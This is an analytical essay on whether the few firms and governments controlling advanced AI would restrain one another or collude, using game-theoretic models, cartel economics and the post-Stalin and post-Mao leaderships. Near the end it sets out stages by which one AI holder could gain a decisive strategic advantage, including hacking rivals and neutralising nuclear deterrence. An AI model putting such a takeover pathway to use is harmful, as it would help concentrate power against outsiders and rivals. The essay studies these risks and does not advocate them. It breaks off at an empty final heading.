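# Whether the few who control advanced AI would restrain one another or collude

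## When powerful actors restrain one another and when they collude

A few firms and governments could come to control the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do most of a society's work. Governments have so far needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and firms have needed workers and customers. These people can resist by striking, deserting, withholding taxes, buying elsewhere or suing. If AI takes over the work, the public will have much less to withhold, and the main check on any one firm or government with advanced AI may be the others that have it too. Political scientists and economists have modeled for decades when a few powerful actors in that position restrain one another and when they join forces against everyone else.

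Armed force is the clearest example of how the public could lose its hold on a ruler. Until now, a dictator has needed a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that an automated police and army, built to follow orders with total loyalty, would let a ruler do without that coalition. Money may have a similar effect. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state that lives off taxes on AI capital with a rentier state, which earns most of its income from a resource such as oil and so has little reason to serve its own people. The comparison works better for citizens' leverage than for their living standards. A ruler with oil money may choose to share it, but citizens have no good way to make him do so. The paper also says most citizens of rentier states live in abject poverty,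 which is wrong for two of its examples, Saudi Arabia and Oman, both high-income countries.

The public would not lose every check at once. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) counts strikes, consumer choice and litigation among people's checks on firms. Strikes lose their force once AI can replace the strikers, but litigation still works as long as courts can make a powerful firm obey. As of December 2026, AI firms still depend on staff, paying customers and judges, so the question is whether that dependence is shrinking, and how fast.

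If the public's checks weaken, three outcomes are possible among AI holders, the firms or states that control some of the most capable AI systems and the computing power to run them. Under mutual restraint, each holder stays within limits because it expects the other holders to act against it otherwise. Under collusion, the holders agree, openly or tacitly, to act together for their own gain at the expense of outsiders, meaning everyone who is not a holder, including citizens, smaller firms and other countries. Under dominance, one holder gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough that it can impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

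Mutual restraint is good for the powerful actors themselves, but whether it is good for outsiders depends on what the limits cover. For example, two firms can leave each other's property alone while both spy on their customers.

Only a few companies control advanced AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American, offer the strongest public models as of December 2026. Chinese firms make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but these trail the American models by some months. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 count in which the same three American firms accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces.

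The United States and China belong on the list as states, though it is less certain how far either government controls AI systems rather than regulating the firms that do. Both have considerable leverage. Any provider that wants to sell in China has to follow Chinese censorship law, as *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) notes, and may find it cheaper to apply the strictest rules to users everywhere. *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) finds that concentration rises further up the supply chain. At the far end, one country may have a near-monopoly on refining a material, and it exercises that power through export licences.

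### Limits that hold without a higher authority

Many accounts of limited government assume that someone enforces the limits. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, reviewed the social science on law and found that most of it assumes either a stable, law-enforcing government or people who are naturally inclined to follow rules. Neither assumption helps much with those who control advanced AI. There is no authority above the United States and China, and there would be none above a firm that became more powerful than its own government.

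In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast argues that limits on a ruler whom nobody can compel must be self-enforcing, meaning that they last only if those able to break them do better by keeping them. His model has one sovereign and two citizens, who can stand for two social groups. The sovereign may respect both citizens or take something from one, but needs the support of at least one to stay in power. If both withdraw their support, the sovereign falls. If only one does, the sovereign survives and that citizen is worse off for having protested. Each citizen therefore wants to resist if the other will and keep quiet otherwise.

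Policing rights is therefore a coordination problem in which citizens have different incentives. The victim has an obvious reason to resist, but the bystander has lost nothing so far, and the sovereign can offer the bystander a share of the takings. Several patterns of behaviour are stable in this model, including one in which the sovereign and one citizen permanently exploit the other citizen.

Weingast's historical example is England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II moved against the Whigs, one of the country's two political factions, while the other, the Tories, supported him. James II then turned on the Tories as well, and in 1688 the two factions combined to replace him with William and Mary. The settlement of 1689 listed things a monarch must not do, so both factions knew in advance which acts called for a joint response, even when the other faction was the first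 victim.

### A worked example with three actors

A example with made-up numbers illustrates the same logic. Suppose there are three AI holders, A, B and C, and A tries to take 3 from B. If B and C both resist, A fails, and B and C each lose 1 in the fight. If only one of them resists, A succeeds, and the one who resisted still loses 1 in the fight.

B loses 3 if it gives in. Resisting reduces that loss to 1 if C helps but raises it to 4 if C stands aside, so B resists if C is going to help and gives in otherwise.

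C's choice is harder, because C is not under attack. Let A offer C a bribe *b* to stand aside, and let *p* be the probability that A, having robbed B, would rob C of 3 next. Suppose C expects B to resist. Joining costs C 1 and ends the matter. Standing aside brings in *b* but carries an expected future loss of 3*p*. C therefore joins only if

3*p* > 1 + *b*.

With no bribe, C joins if its chance of being the next victim is above 1/3. With a bribe of 1, the chance has to be above 2/3. With a bribe of 2, it would have to be above 1, so C never joins, even when it is certain to be next.

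A can afford that bribe if all 3 pass from B to A, because A can then give 2 to C and keep 1. A would be paying C with B's own property, which is the main reason to doubt that rivalry among a few powerful actors will protect the weakest of them. B might bid against A for C's help, and should be willing to pay up to 2 (the 3 it would save minus the 1 it would lose by resisting). But A can outbid B when C has little fear of being next.

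All this assumed that C could count on B to resist. If C thinks B will resist only with probability *q*, the condition becomes 3*pq* > 1 + *b*, because joining a fight that B then abandons leaves C poorer and still exposed. At *p* = 1/2 and no bribe, C joins only if *q* is above 2/3. A shared red line, meaning a clear rule that B and C have both announced and can both see A breaking, raises *q* without changing anyone's interests. A vague rule lowers *q*, since B and C may each wonder whether the other regards the act as a violation. Hadfield and Weingast reach a similar conclusion about law in general. They argue that ordinary people can punish wrongdoing without a central enforcer if they share one public scheme for deciding what counts as wrong, and that the scheme needs to be stable, open, general and clear.

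Higher stakes also make C harder to bribe. If C stood to lose 30 in the next round instead of 3, a bribe of 2 would stop working once *p* passed 1/10. A bid for total dominance might therefore provoke more resistance than a series of small grabs, each too minor to fight over. An actor that understands this will prefer the small grabs.

The restraint that protects holders from one another gives outsiders almost no protection. Suppose B is the public of a country in which AI does the work. B can no longer resist effectively, so under these rules C's resistance alone achieves nothing. Even if C could stop A alone, it would have little reason to, because *p* is probably low. A firm that cheats its customers or a government that silences its citizens has not shown that it will attack a rival holder next.

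This simplified example assumes that B and C both see what A did and know the payoffs, that joint resistance always works, and that A is no stronger after robbing B than before. The last assumption is the most likely to fail for AI, because computing power taken from one rival could help A against the next. C's best chance to resist would then be when A robs B, and C may not recognise it in time.

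### Whether a promise to an ally is worth anything

C also has to ask whether A will keep its side of the bargain once B is gone. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) models this problem. In the model, a ruler collects an income *R* from an island and has to defeat challengers, who arrive at random at an average rate λ. The ruler needs captains to win, and they fight only if they expect to be paid after the battle, when the ruler would rather keep the money.

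If each captain deals with the ruler alone and cannot see how the others are treated, the ruler can cheat some of them without the rest finding out. The captains know this, so the ruler can credibly recruit only a small force. If the captains instead meet regularly at court, they all learn when the ruler cheats one of them, and they all withdraw, leaving the ruler undefended against the next challenger. The ruler then does better by keeping promises when a future with loyal, paid captains is worth at least *R*/(*r* + λ), where *R* is the ruler's income, *r* is the rate at which the ruler discounts future income, and λ is the rate at which challengers arrive. This is the value to the ruler of keeping all the income until the next challenger arrives. Myerson proves that absolute rulers would gain from being bound in this way, because they would always do better with more captains than they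 can credibly promise to keep.

This arrangement protects only the captains. Myerson states that the contract is between a leader and active supporters, and that the general population is not a party to it. The captains are also protected only while the ruler might face a challenger. If λ is zero, so that no challenger will ever come, the ruler gains nothing by paying captains and stops. An automated army would have much the same effect, because there would be no captains to pay.

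A written constitution can extend the bargain to more people, though not necessarily to all. In *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015) argue that a constitution keeps itself in force if it lowers the stakes of politics for citizens and elites, gives citizens clear focal points for joint action against officials, and can adapt over time. Their example is the Takings Clause of the United States Constitution, which bars the federal government from taking private property without compensation. Its drafters meant it to protect, among other things, property in slaves. Slaveholders then had less to fear from the new government and more reason to keep to the bargain. The clause is the kind of self-enforcing limit that Weingast's theory recommends, but it shows that such a limit can protect one group while harming another, in this case the people whom the slaveholders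 enslaved.

Many constitutions do not last. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, put the half-life of democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 at sixteen years.

### How a cartel holds together

Economists ask how firms that ought to compete manage to cooperate against their customers. The standard explanation also relies on the threat of punishment by other firms in the group.

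Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, set out the basic case in a report for the European Commission. Suppose *n* firms sell the same product at the same cost. If they all charge the monopoly price they share a profit of π each period, so each earns π/*n*. A firm that slightly undercuts the rest takes the whole π for one period. The others respond by cutting prices to cost, and nobody earns anything above a normal return again. Let δ be the weight that a firm puts on the next period's profit compared with this one's, so that at δ = 0.9 a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now. Keeping to the agreement is worth

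π/*n* × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / [*n*(1 − δ)].

Cheating is worth π. The agreement holds if the former is at least as large as the latter, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

To keep colluding, two firms need to place a weight of at least 0.5 on future profits, three need 0.67, four need 0.75, and ten need 0.9. Extra members make collusion harder because each firm has a smaller share to protect and more of the market to take from the others.

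These thresholds are low. Ivaldi and colleagues restate the condition as an interest rate, showing that *n* firms can sustain collusion at any rate up to 1/(*n* − 1) per period, which is 100% for two firms and 33% for four. Almost any business is patient enough for that, so the basic model predicts tacit collusion nearly everywhere that a few firms dominate. But Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007), in *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, studied the European Commission's merger decisions and concluded that the Commission treats tacit collusion as rare and largely confined to markets with two firms of roughly equal size. This evidence reflects one regulator's beliefs and would not include undetected cartels, but it suggests that the complications matter more than the basic condition.

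Ivaldi and colleagues examine many factors that affect collusion, and several bear on AI. Slow responses make cheating more attractive. If two firms need four periods to react to a price cut, the weight they must place on future profits to sustain collusion rises from 0.5 to about 0.84. Unequal market shares also make collusion harder, because a firm with a fifth of the market gains more by cheating and needs a weight of 0.8. New entrants have the same effect, since they will erode the future profits that give members a reason to cooperate. Fast growth makes collusion easier if the number of firms stays fixed; when demand doubles every period, two firms need a weight of only 0.25. Collusion is harder in innovative markets, where a firm that expects to leap ahead of its rivals has less to fear from their retaliation.

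The AI industry's high barriers to entry and fast growth favour collusion among the leading firms, but its rapid innovation discourages it. It is hard to say in the abstract which effect is larger.

Punishment also has to be credible. The cheat must lose more from it than it gained by cheating, and the other firms must want to carry it out when the time comes. In the basic model they do, because once trust is gone, each firm's best response to low prices is to charge a low price too. Harsher punishments, such as selling at a loss to drive out the offender, are credible only if the firms have some further long-term reason to carry them out. AI holders can threaten one another in many ways, from withholding chips to sabotage, and a threat that would badly hurt the holder making it is doubtful for the same reason.

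The model is narrow. It assumes that the firms are identical, that they see a price cut as soon as it happens, that no court intervenes, and that there is no known final period. The firms need no explicit agreement or even communication, since each only has to expect the others to retaliate. But they must still reach a shared understanding of what they are not supposed to do. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether an unspoken rule against upsetting competitors forbids only price cuts or also improvements in quality. AI firms would face this question constantly, because their products improve every few months.

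### Catching the cheats

George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that the central difficulty for any cartel is information. The firms all want to collude, but each would profit by defecting, which means secretly breaking the agreement while the others keep it. The cartel therefore has to enforce the agreement, mostly by finding out who has cut prices.

Firms in a cartel often have to infer cheating from evidence that could also be bad luck, such as an unexpected loss of customers. Carlton and Peltzman's *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a game of dice. A player who expects to lose 30% of rounds may just be unlucky if he loses 20 of 50, but should suspect the dice if he loses 400 of 1,000. A cartel member likewise has to decide how much bad luck to tolerate before starting a price war.

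More observations make cheating harder to hide. If a rival has a 1% chance of learning about each secret discount, a firm that gives discounts to 100 customers has a 63% chance of being discovered, and one that gives them to 1,000 is almost certain to be. Stigler also calculated how much business a cheat could take from one rival before arousing suspicion. With two sellers, and buyers who return to their usual supplier 95% of the time, the limit was 6.9% of average sales with 20 buyers and 1.5% with 400.

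Stigler concluded from this that collusion will often work against small buyers even where it fails against large ones. A cartel member may risk a secret discount to win a large buyer, but none would bother to cheat for one small customer. A government or big company that buys AI services might be able to tempt one firm into undercutting the others, but a household could not.

Openness can also help a cartel. When governments publish every sealed bid with the bidder's name and price, rivals learn immediately who undercut whom. Stigler predicted that collusion would work best against buyers who report prices fully and honestly.

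Imperfect information can also lead firms to punish rivals that have not cheated. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a version of the two-firm model in which demand sometimes vanishes by chance, and a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether it was unlucky or its rival cheated. If the chance of such a shock is μ, collusion backed by a permanent price war requires a discount factor δ ≥ 1/[2(1 − μ)]. At μ = 0.2 the threshold is 0.63, and above μ = 0.5 such collusion fails however patient the firms are. The firms sometimes fight price wars when nobody has cheated, because if they always excused lost sales as bad luck, either firm could cheat without being punished. AI holders who police a limit on one another's research would face the same problem with far more at stake.

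### The same conditions favour restraint and collusion

Theories of mutual restraint and of collusion rely on some of the same conditions. Patient actors worry that a violator will target them next, but they also value a cartel's future profits. Actors who can see one another's conduct can recognise a violation together, and firms can use the same visibility to catch a secret price cut. An inspector who can confirm that a rival is keeping a safety promise can probably also confirm that it is keeping a promise not to compete.

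Small numbers also make both collusion and restraint easier, though restraint can be harder with two actors than with three. A cartel is easiest to sustain with two firms. But the coalition that stops A in the three-actor example needs a C, and with only two holders, no third party can help the victim. The two can still deter each other directly if each can do the other serious harm. As numbers grow beyond three, an aggressor has more bystanders to buy off, and each bystander has more reason to leave the fighting to someone else.

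Whether the holders of advanced AI restrain one another or collude depends more on what their shared limit forbids and who can enforce it than on how many holders there are or how transparent they are to one another. The same threats can enforce a price agreement, where defection helps customers, or an agreement not to build dangerous weapons, where defection harms nearly everyone. Outsiders do better when they can still reward a defector or punish a conspiracy through purchases, votes, competition law or the entry of new firms, but AI might weaken all of these powers.

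Restraint and collusion both break down when the actors no longer have reason to care about future dealings with one another. An actor about to gain an irreversible lead has no retaliation to fear and no shared profits to protect. How far either theory applies therefore depends on whether AI that speeds up AI research could produce such a lead, or whether the others could catch up.

Short of that, the models allow both restraint and collusion and do not predict which will occur. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory in their own field explains little about how a particular industry comes to coordinate on a collusive outcome, or on which one. The evidence has to come from groups that faced the choice, such as the Soviet and Chinese party leaders after Stalin and Mao, who had good reason to fear the next dictator and no court to protect them.

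## Soviet and Chinese party leaders after Stalin and Mao

In October 1952 Joseph Stalin denounced two of his oldest colleagues, Vyacheslav Molotov and Anastas Mikoyan, before the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee. Historians agree that he meant to get rid of the older leaders, but he died on 5 March 1953. About ten men then ran the country. Soviet citizens could not vote them out or sue them, and had little hope of striking, so only the other leaders could stop any one of them. China's leaders were in much the same position after Mao Zedong died in September 1976. Both groups had seen what an unchecked ruler did to his colleagues, so if insiders can ever restrain one another without help from the public, these leaders should have managed it.

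### The arrest of Beria

Lavrentiy Beria ran the interior ministry, including the political police, and supervised the atomic bomb programme. Joseph Torigian (2022), in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, reconstructs his fall from archives and memoirs that often contradict one another. Beria tried hard to be liked. He got Molotov's wife out of prison, and Nikita Khrushchev complained that Beria rang him to ask why he had not called. Beria's policy views were close to his colleagues'.

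Beria's colleagues feared him for what he controlled. His ministry held files that could show who had approved which killings under Stalin. Khrushchev and Georgy Malenkov, the premier, would not talk in Malenkov's home because they thought Beria was listening, though they later found that he was not. Torigian finds no reliable evidence that Beria was planning a coup, but his colleagues could not rule one out.

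Khrushchev sounded out the others one at a time about removing Beria. He told Kliment Voroshilov nothing of the plan, because Voroshilov began by praising Beria. By Khrushchev's account, Lazar Kaganovich first asked who else supported the plan, and agreed when he heard that they had a majority. Kaganovich later denied asking. If he did ask, he was facing the coordination problem in Weingast's model, where it is safe to resist only if others will too. Because Khrushchev spoke to them separately, he could also have misled each man about what the others thought.

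The plotters needed soldiers as well, since Beria's men guarded the Kremlin and could have arrested anyone who voted against him. One marshal refused to help, but General Kirill Moskalenko and Marshal Georgy Zhukov agreed. Zhukov believed Beria had once tried to have him arrested. On 26 June they waited with other officers next to the room where the Presidium, the party's top committee, was meeting. Khrushchev recalled that Malenkov held no formal vote before pressing a hidden button to call the officers in. Some members seem to have had no warning, and Zhukov thought they took the officers' arrival for a military coup.

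Zhukov had arranged an exercise outside Moscow to draw away the district's commander, a supporter of Beria. Two tank divisions moved into the capital, and around midnight thirty armed officers replaced the guards around the building where the plotters were holding Beria. The army then took him to a bunker. The party's rules allowed him to defend himself before the Central Committee and required a two-thirds vote to expel him from it. His colleagues kept him from appearing there, probably because he could have accused them in return. A special court that included Moskalenko condemned him, and he was dead by the end of the year.

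The insiders stopped the man they feared most, but they had to break the rules meant to protect them all. They acted because they all feared him, and keeping the plan secret gave them time, but it would have failed without officers willing to carry it out.

The army also decided the next contest. In June 1957 a majority of the Presidium tried to remove Khrushchev, who by then led the party. Zhukov, now defence minister, refused to accept the decision and used military planes to bring Central Committee members to Moscow, where they kept Khrushchev in office. Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov a few months later. In 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues, whom he had humiliated for years, removed him. Torigian argues that they acted to save their careers, since Khrushchev had promised to bring younger people into the Presidium. When Leonid Brezhnev, one of the plotters, heard that Khrushchev might have found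 out about the plot, he wept and said they would all be shot.

### How a leader can outgrow his colleagues

Insiders often bring down dictators. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means other than a natural death or a constitutional process. He could establish the cause for 303 of them.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
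|---|---|---|
| Removed by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The count shows who removes dictators, but not that insiders keep them within limits. Many of the 205 were replaced by another dictator. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, also finds that since the Cold War coups have accounted for a smaller share of exits and popular revolts for a larger one. If AI made revolt hopeless, it would remove a check that had been growing in importance.

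In Svolik's model, a dictator's allies can punish him effectively only by replacing him, and a rebellion may fail and get them killed. They also cannot see clearly what he is doing. If he moves a loyal officer into an important command, they may not be sure that he is grabbing power, or may think the move too small to risk their lives over. Each time they let such a move pass, he becomes a little stronger and a rebellion becomes a little less likely to succeed. After enough of these gains, he no longer has to fear a rebellion.

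Svolik calls a leader a contested autocrat while his allies can still threaten him, and an established autocrat once they no longer can. He expects few leaders to become established. For example, if a leader needs five successful power grabs and has an 80% chance of surviving each, he completes all five only about a third of the time. Stalin became an established autocrat and died in office.

Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, ask when formal institutions such as a politburo can help the allies. In their model the regime earns 1 in a good year and nothing in a bad one, and the ruler has promised the allies a share. If he keeps that share for himself, they may rebel. Their condition for an honest ruler amounts to

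φ × *F* ≥ *s*,

where φ is the chance that a rebellion removes him, *F* is the value to him of staying in power after this year, and *s* is the share he owes the allies.

Suppose six years in ten are good, *s* is 0.4, φ is 0.5, and the ruler values next year's income at 75% of this year's. If a council meets regularly and lets the allies check the accounts, *F* is 1.08. Cheating then costs the ruler 0.54 on average and gains him 0.4, so he pays. Without the meetings, the allies cannot tell a bad year from theft and have to consider rebelling in both. An honest ruler may then lose power through bad luck, which lowers *F* to about 0.68 and the average cost of cheating to about 0.34. Because that is less than the 0.4 he gains, he cheats.

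The meetings no longer restrain the ruler once he is too strong. If φ falls to 0.2, he loses only about 0.22 by cheating, even when the allies can see everything, because they can do little to stop him.

The leaders under Stalin could run an orderly committee when no one among them was dominant. Boix and Svolik point out that the formal rules of the Politburo, as the Presidium was called before 1952, barely changed after Stalin's purges of 1936–38, but Stalin now decided who came, when they met and what they discussed. Then his health failed and he was often away from Moscow. Between 1950 and 1952 the other leaders met without him about 40 times a year, in a government committee with clear membership and procedures.

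### China's term limits

China's transition also began with an arrest, when palace guards seized the Gang of Four, a radical faction that included Mao's widow, in October 1976. By 1981 Deng Xiaoping had pushed aside Mao's chosen successor, Hua Guofeng. Deng had warned in 1980 that concentrating too much power led to arbitrary rule, and the constitution of 1982 limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. Party leaders gradually added unwritten norms that senior figures would retire at a certain age, top committees would meet regularly and decide by consensus, and a successor would be in place well before a leader left. Jiang Zemin gave up the party leadership in 2002 and Hu Jintao did so in 2012.

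China's term limit applied to the presidency, which is largely ceremonial. Power lies with the party's general secretary and with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Neither the constitution nor the party charter limited how long anyone could hold those two jobs.

Xi Jinping became head of both the party and its Central Military Commission in November 2012. Over the next two years he set up and chaired new commissions on security and economic reform. An anti-corruption campaign disciplined more than a million party members in his first term. In 2014 it reached Zhou Yongkang, a former head of domestic security and a retired member of the Politburo Standing Committee. Party leaders had until then left the committee's retired members alone. The campaign also reached Xu Caihou, formerly one of the army's most senior officers. Xi broke up the army's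 four powerful headquarters departments at the start of 2016, and that October the party named him its "core". In July 2017 the party removed Sun Zhengcai, whom many had expected to be a future leader, and the party congress that autumn promoted no obvious successor.

In March 2018 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, abolished the presidential term limit by 2,958 votes to 2, with three abstentions. Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022 and as president in 2023.

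A published limit is supposed to help people resist together, because everyone can see when a ruler breaks it. The plan to remove this one was public weeks in advance, yet almost nobody in the chamber objected. By then Xi had already dealt with the army, the security services and the question of a successor, in steps that could each be explained in other ways, such as fighting corruption or modernising the armed forces. Each purge also opened up jobs for other officials, which gave them less reason to defend the person being removed.

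Svolik, writing before Xi took office, argued that China's institutions had constrained Jiang and Hu because each led one of two evenly balanced coalitions, while Mao and Deng had been too dominant for any rule to hold. The removal of presidential term limits in 2018 fits that theory, but it would have been hard to predict from the theory because no one can directly measure the balance of power inside the Politburo. After a rule has collapsed, it is easy to conclude that the leader must have been too strong.

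### Whether rules or reputations decided

In January 2017 Torigian suggested that Xi would probably face no real constraints if he decided not to choose a successor at that year's party congress, because Deng had never created strong institutions. On his account, Deng ruled much as Mao had. The Politburo Standing Committee met irregularly in the 1980s because Deng did not want meetings at which others could disagree with him. In 1987 Deng removed the general secretary, Hu Yaobang, without following the party's procedures. Hu's successor, Zhao Ziyang, described himself while acting head of the party as just a big secretary.

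Torigian also finds that personal prestige, damaging information, control of armed men and the choice of which committee decided mattered more in winning power than offers of rewards or policies. Many political scientists, including some on whom Svolik draws, suppose instead that a contender gathers support by making the best offer. In August 1977, less than a month after Deng had returned to work, a military audience stood and applauded when his portrait appeared on the stage. Hua, still the country's leader, had no comparable war record. In the Soviet Union, Khrushchev won even though he was often abrasive towards colleagues and Malenkov was readier to share power.

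This conflicts with Svolik's account less than it appears to. Svolik also says that dictatorships have no neutral authority to enforce agreements and that violence ultimately settles conflicts. And prestige may work partly by letting each insider see whom the others will follow, as any general who was still undecided must have seen from that applause. Boix and Svolik doubt that such shared expectations matter much when lives are at stake, and place more emphasis on who holds power. The evidence from 1953 supports both sides. Kaganovich apparently wanted to know what the others would do, but their agreement would have been useless without Moskalenko's men.

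In *Constraining Dictatorship*, Anne Meng argues that a rule binds a leader only if it gives a particular rival real power, for example as vice president or defence minister. That rival can then build a following, and others know whom to rally behind if the leader cheats them. Having a ruling party or a legislature is not enough. Between 1946 and 2008, autocracies had a ruling party 87% of the time and a legislature 85% of the time, yet 44% of their leadership changes were not peaceful.

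She compares Tanzania with Guinea, two one-party states that became independent at about the same time. Tanzania adopted term limits, named the vice president as successor and kept people in that job long enough to matter. The same party still governs after four peaceful handovers. In Guinea, Ahmed Sékou Touré left the defence minister's post empty for more than half his time in office and replaced its holders after less than three years on average. When he died in 1984, the army took over and abolished the party, the parliament and the constitution.

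A weakness of the comparison is that a leader who shares out powerful posts may never have been strong enough to refuse. Sharing the posts would then be a result of a balance of power as much as a cause of it. Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, gives one reason a leader who could refuse might still agree: a good succession rule lowers the risk of a coup, because the heir can expect to gain power by waiting.

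Meng's test, which asks whether a leader has given other elites posts with real power, explains China after 2012 better than the term limit does. Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping had both served as vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission before they took over, which gave each of them standing in the army. Xi gave no civilian that post at the congresses of 2017 and 2022. Meng describes China as a highly institutionalised dictatorship whose constitution stands above the leader, which is hard to reconcile with the removal of the presidential term limit in 2018.

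Insiders have sometimes restrained one another for much longer. Mexico had more than 50 presidents in its first four decades of independence, and generals were still fighting over the office in the 1920s. Boix and Svolik describe how Plutarco Elías Calles brought the rival factions into a single party in 1929, when no strongman could seize power. From the mid-1930s, each president served six years, chose his successor and left office. This arrangement lasted until the party lost the presidency in 2000.

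### Who was protected

Losing a power struggle became much safer for party leaders after Stalin and Mao. Under Stalin, the losers could expect to be shot. When Molotov and Malenkov failed to oust Khrushchev in 1957, he sent Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador and Malenkov to run a power station. Khrushchev retired on a pension after he was ousted in 1964. After Deng Xiaoping displaced Hua Guofeng as China's leader, Hua kept a seat on the Central Committee until 2002.

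The public gained too, though it could not enforce these gains. The Soviet leaders released more than a million prisoners in 1953, ended mass terror and brought the political police under party control. Beria had promoted several of the early reforms himself, including a ban on torture. Whatever his motives, this counted against him, because his colleagues feared that he was becoming popular. They saw a member of the group who offered something to outsiders as a threat.

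Leaders who shared power still used force against people outside the leadership. Soviet leaders agreed to invade Hungary in 1956, and in 1962 soldiers killed about two dozen people during a strike in the Soviet city of Novocherkassk. In China in 1989, Deng used the army against the protests centred on Tiananmen Square, despite what Torigian describes as widespread opposition within the party, the state and the military. Mexico's arrangement kept the peace among politicians for decades but gave voters almost no chance to elect anyone else.

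### How far the comparison with AI goes

The party leaders' hidden accumulation of power has a close parallel in AI. An AI holder can train and use a powerful model internally before anyone outside knows what it can do, and each step, such as another data centre or a government contract, has an ordinary commercial explanation. Rivals may therefore see each gain without recognising how much power the holder has accumulated. AI holders could also fear becoming the next target, as the party leaders did, and that fear would be stronger if one holder's systems could read the others' secrets, as Beria's colleagues believed he could.

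Those who control advanced AI may not need subordinates as these party leaders did. In Boix and Svolik's model, a ruler needs allies only to make up the difference between his own power and the power it takes to govern. AI that replaces officials and soldiers would shrink that difference, perhaps to nothing. It would also make a plot like the one against Beria in 1953 much harder. Khrushchev and the other plotters won by persuading officers, and one of the men they asked felt able to refuse. They would have had nobody to persuade if machines under Beria's control had guarded the Kremlin.

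AI firms also differ from a politburo in what they can do to one another. Beria's colleagues had him seized at a meeting, but a firm cannot arrest the head of a rival. It can compete, sue, withhold supplies or appeal to a government that is, for now, stronger than any of the firms. Party leaders also shared an interest in preserving the party, and Torigian thinks this is partly why losers gave up quietly. Hua chose not to fight Deng because he shared that interest. The American and Chinese governments do not belong to any organisation that either would accept defeat to preserve.

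The closest parallel is probably inside a single AI company or government, where directors, senior staff and officials might have to restrain their own chief. They would face the same problem as Xi's colleagues, possibly with less time. The vote of March 2018 came more than five years after Xi became party leader, and in that time his colleagues could have objected at a party congress and several Central Committee meetings.

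## AI that speeds up AI research, and whether a leader can be caught

Xi Jinping's colleagues had more than five years to stop him. The rivals of a leading AI holder might have far less time, because AI can do part of the research that produces better AI. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, each model speeds up work on the next. A holder that starts slightly ahead has the best AI for doing research, so it improves faster than its rivals and its lead grows. Eventually it may have no reason to fear any of them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) raise the possibility that a small initial US lead in AI could compound into a much larger one.

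The example with holders A, B and C assumed that A was no stronger after robbing B than before. With recursive self-improvement, A would pull ahead without robbing anyone, as long as B and C left it alone. B and C would do best to resist early, when A has not yet harmed either of them and may not look dangerous.

The argument fails if rivals can copy the leader's advances about as fast as the leader makes them, or if a lead in research does not give the leader power over anyone else.

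### From a research lead to dominance

A holder would probably have to reach a decisive strategic advantage, the lasting power to impose its will on all rivals, in stages:

1. Its AI improves its own successors faster than rivals can improve theirs.
2. Better AI earns it more money, which buys more chips, electricity and staff.
3. Its AI breaks into rivals' computer systems faster than they can repair the flaws, while its own systems stay secure.
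4. It develops weapons and defences that defeat any rival's armed forces, including their nuclear weapons.
5. It prevents every rival from recovering.

Nuclear weapons are probably the hardest obstacle to turning a lead in AI into a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give one state such an advantage only if it undermined other states' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. That is a demanding standard, because a country that could win a war may still not dare to fight it. Katzke and Futerman write that the United States might ultimately defeat China but would not risk losing a major city to do so.

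A made-up example shows how reliable a defence would have to be. If 100 warheads survive a first strike and the defender has a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. To bring that down to 1%, the defender would need about a 99.99% chance of stopping each warhead. It would also have to trust that figure without having tested the defence in a war. Patell and Guest call the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage deeply uncertain for this kind of reason.

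The economic stage is also doubtful, mainly because it may be slow. Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could develop their own AI and keep rough military parity. They think a decisive advantage requires an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap. A leader might gain an advantage in hacking first, because it needs less physical equipment than building an army, but a country that has lost its computer networks may still be able to retaliate with submarines.

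A firm has the additional problem that it has no army and operates under a government that does. Patell and Guest point out that the American government could buy strategically important AI from firms or form closer ties with them, and that foreign governments may assume such ties even where few exist. A firm's research lead could therefore give its government a military lead, and the firm might not be in charge.

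Dominating one's own citizens takes fewer steps than dominating other states. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence that could give a state an advantage abroad would also give the people who control it unprecedented power at home. Citizens have no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so a government that other states can still deter might already be too strong for its own public to restrain.

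### What Anthropic and OpenAI's research showed in 2026

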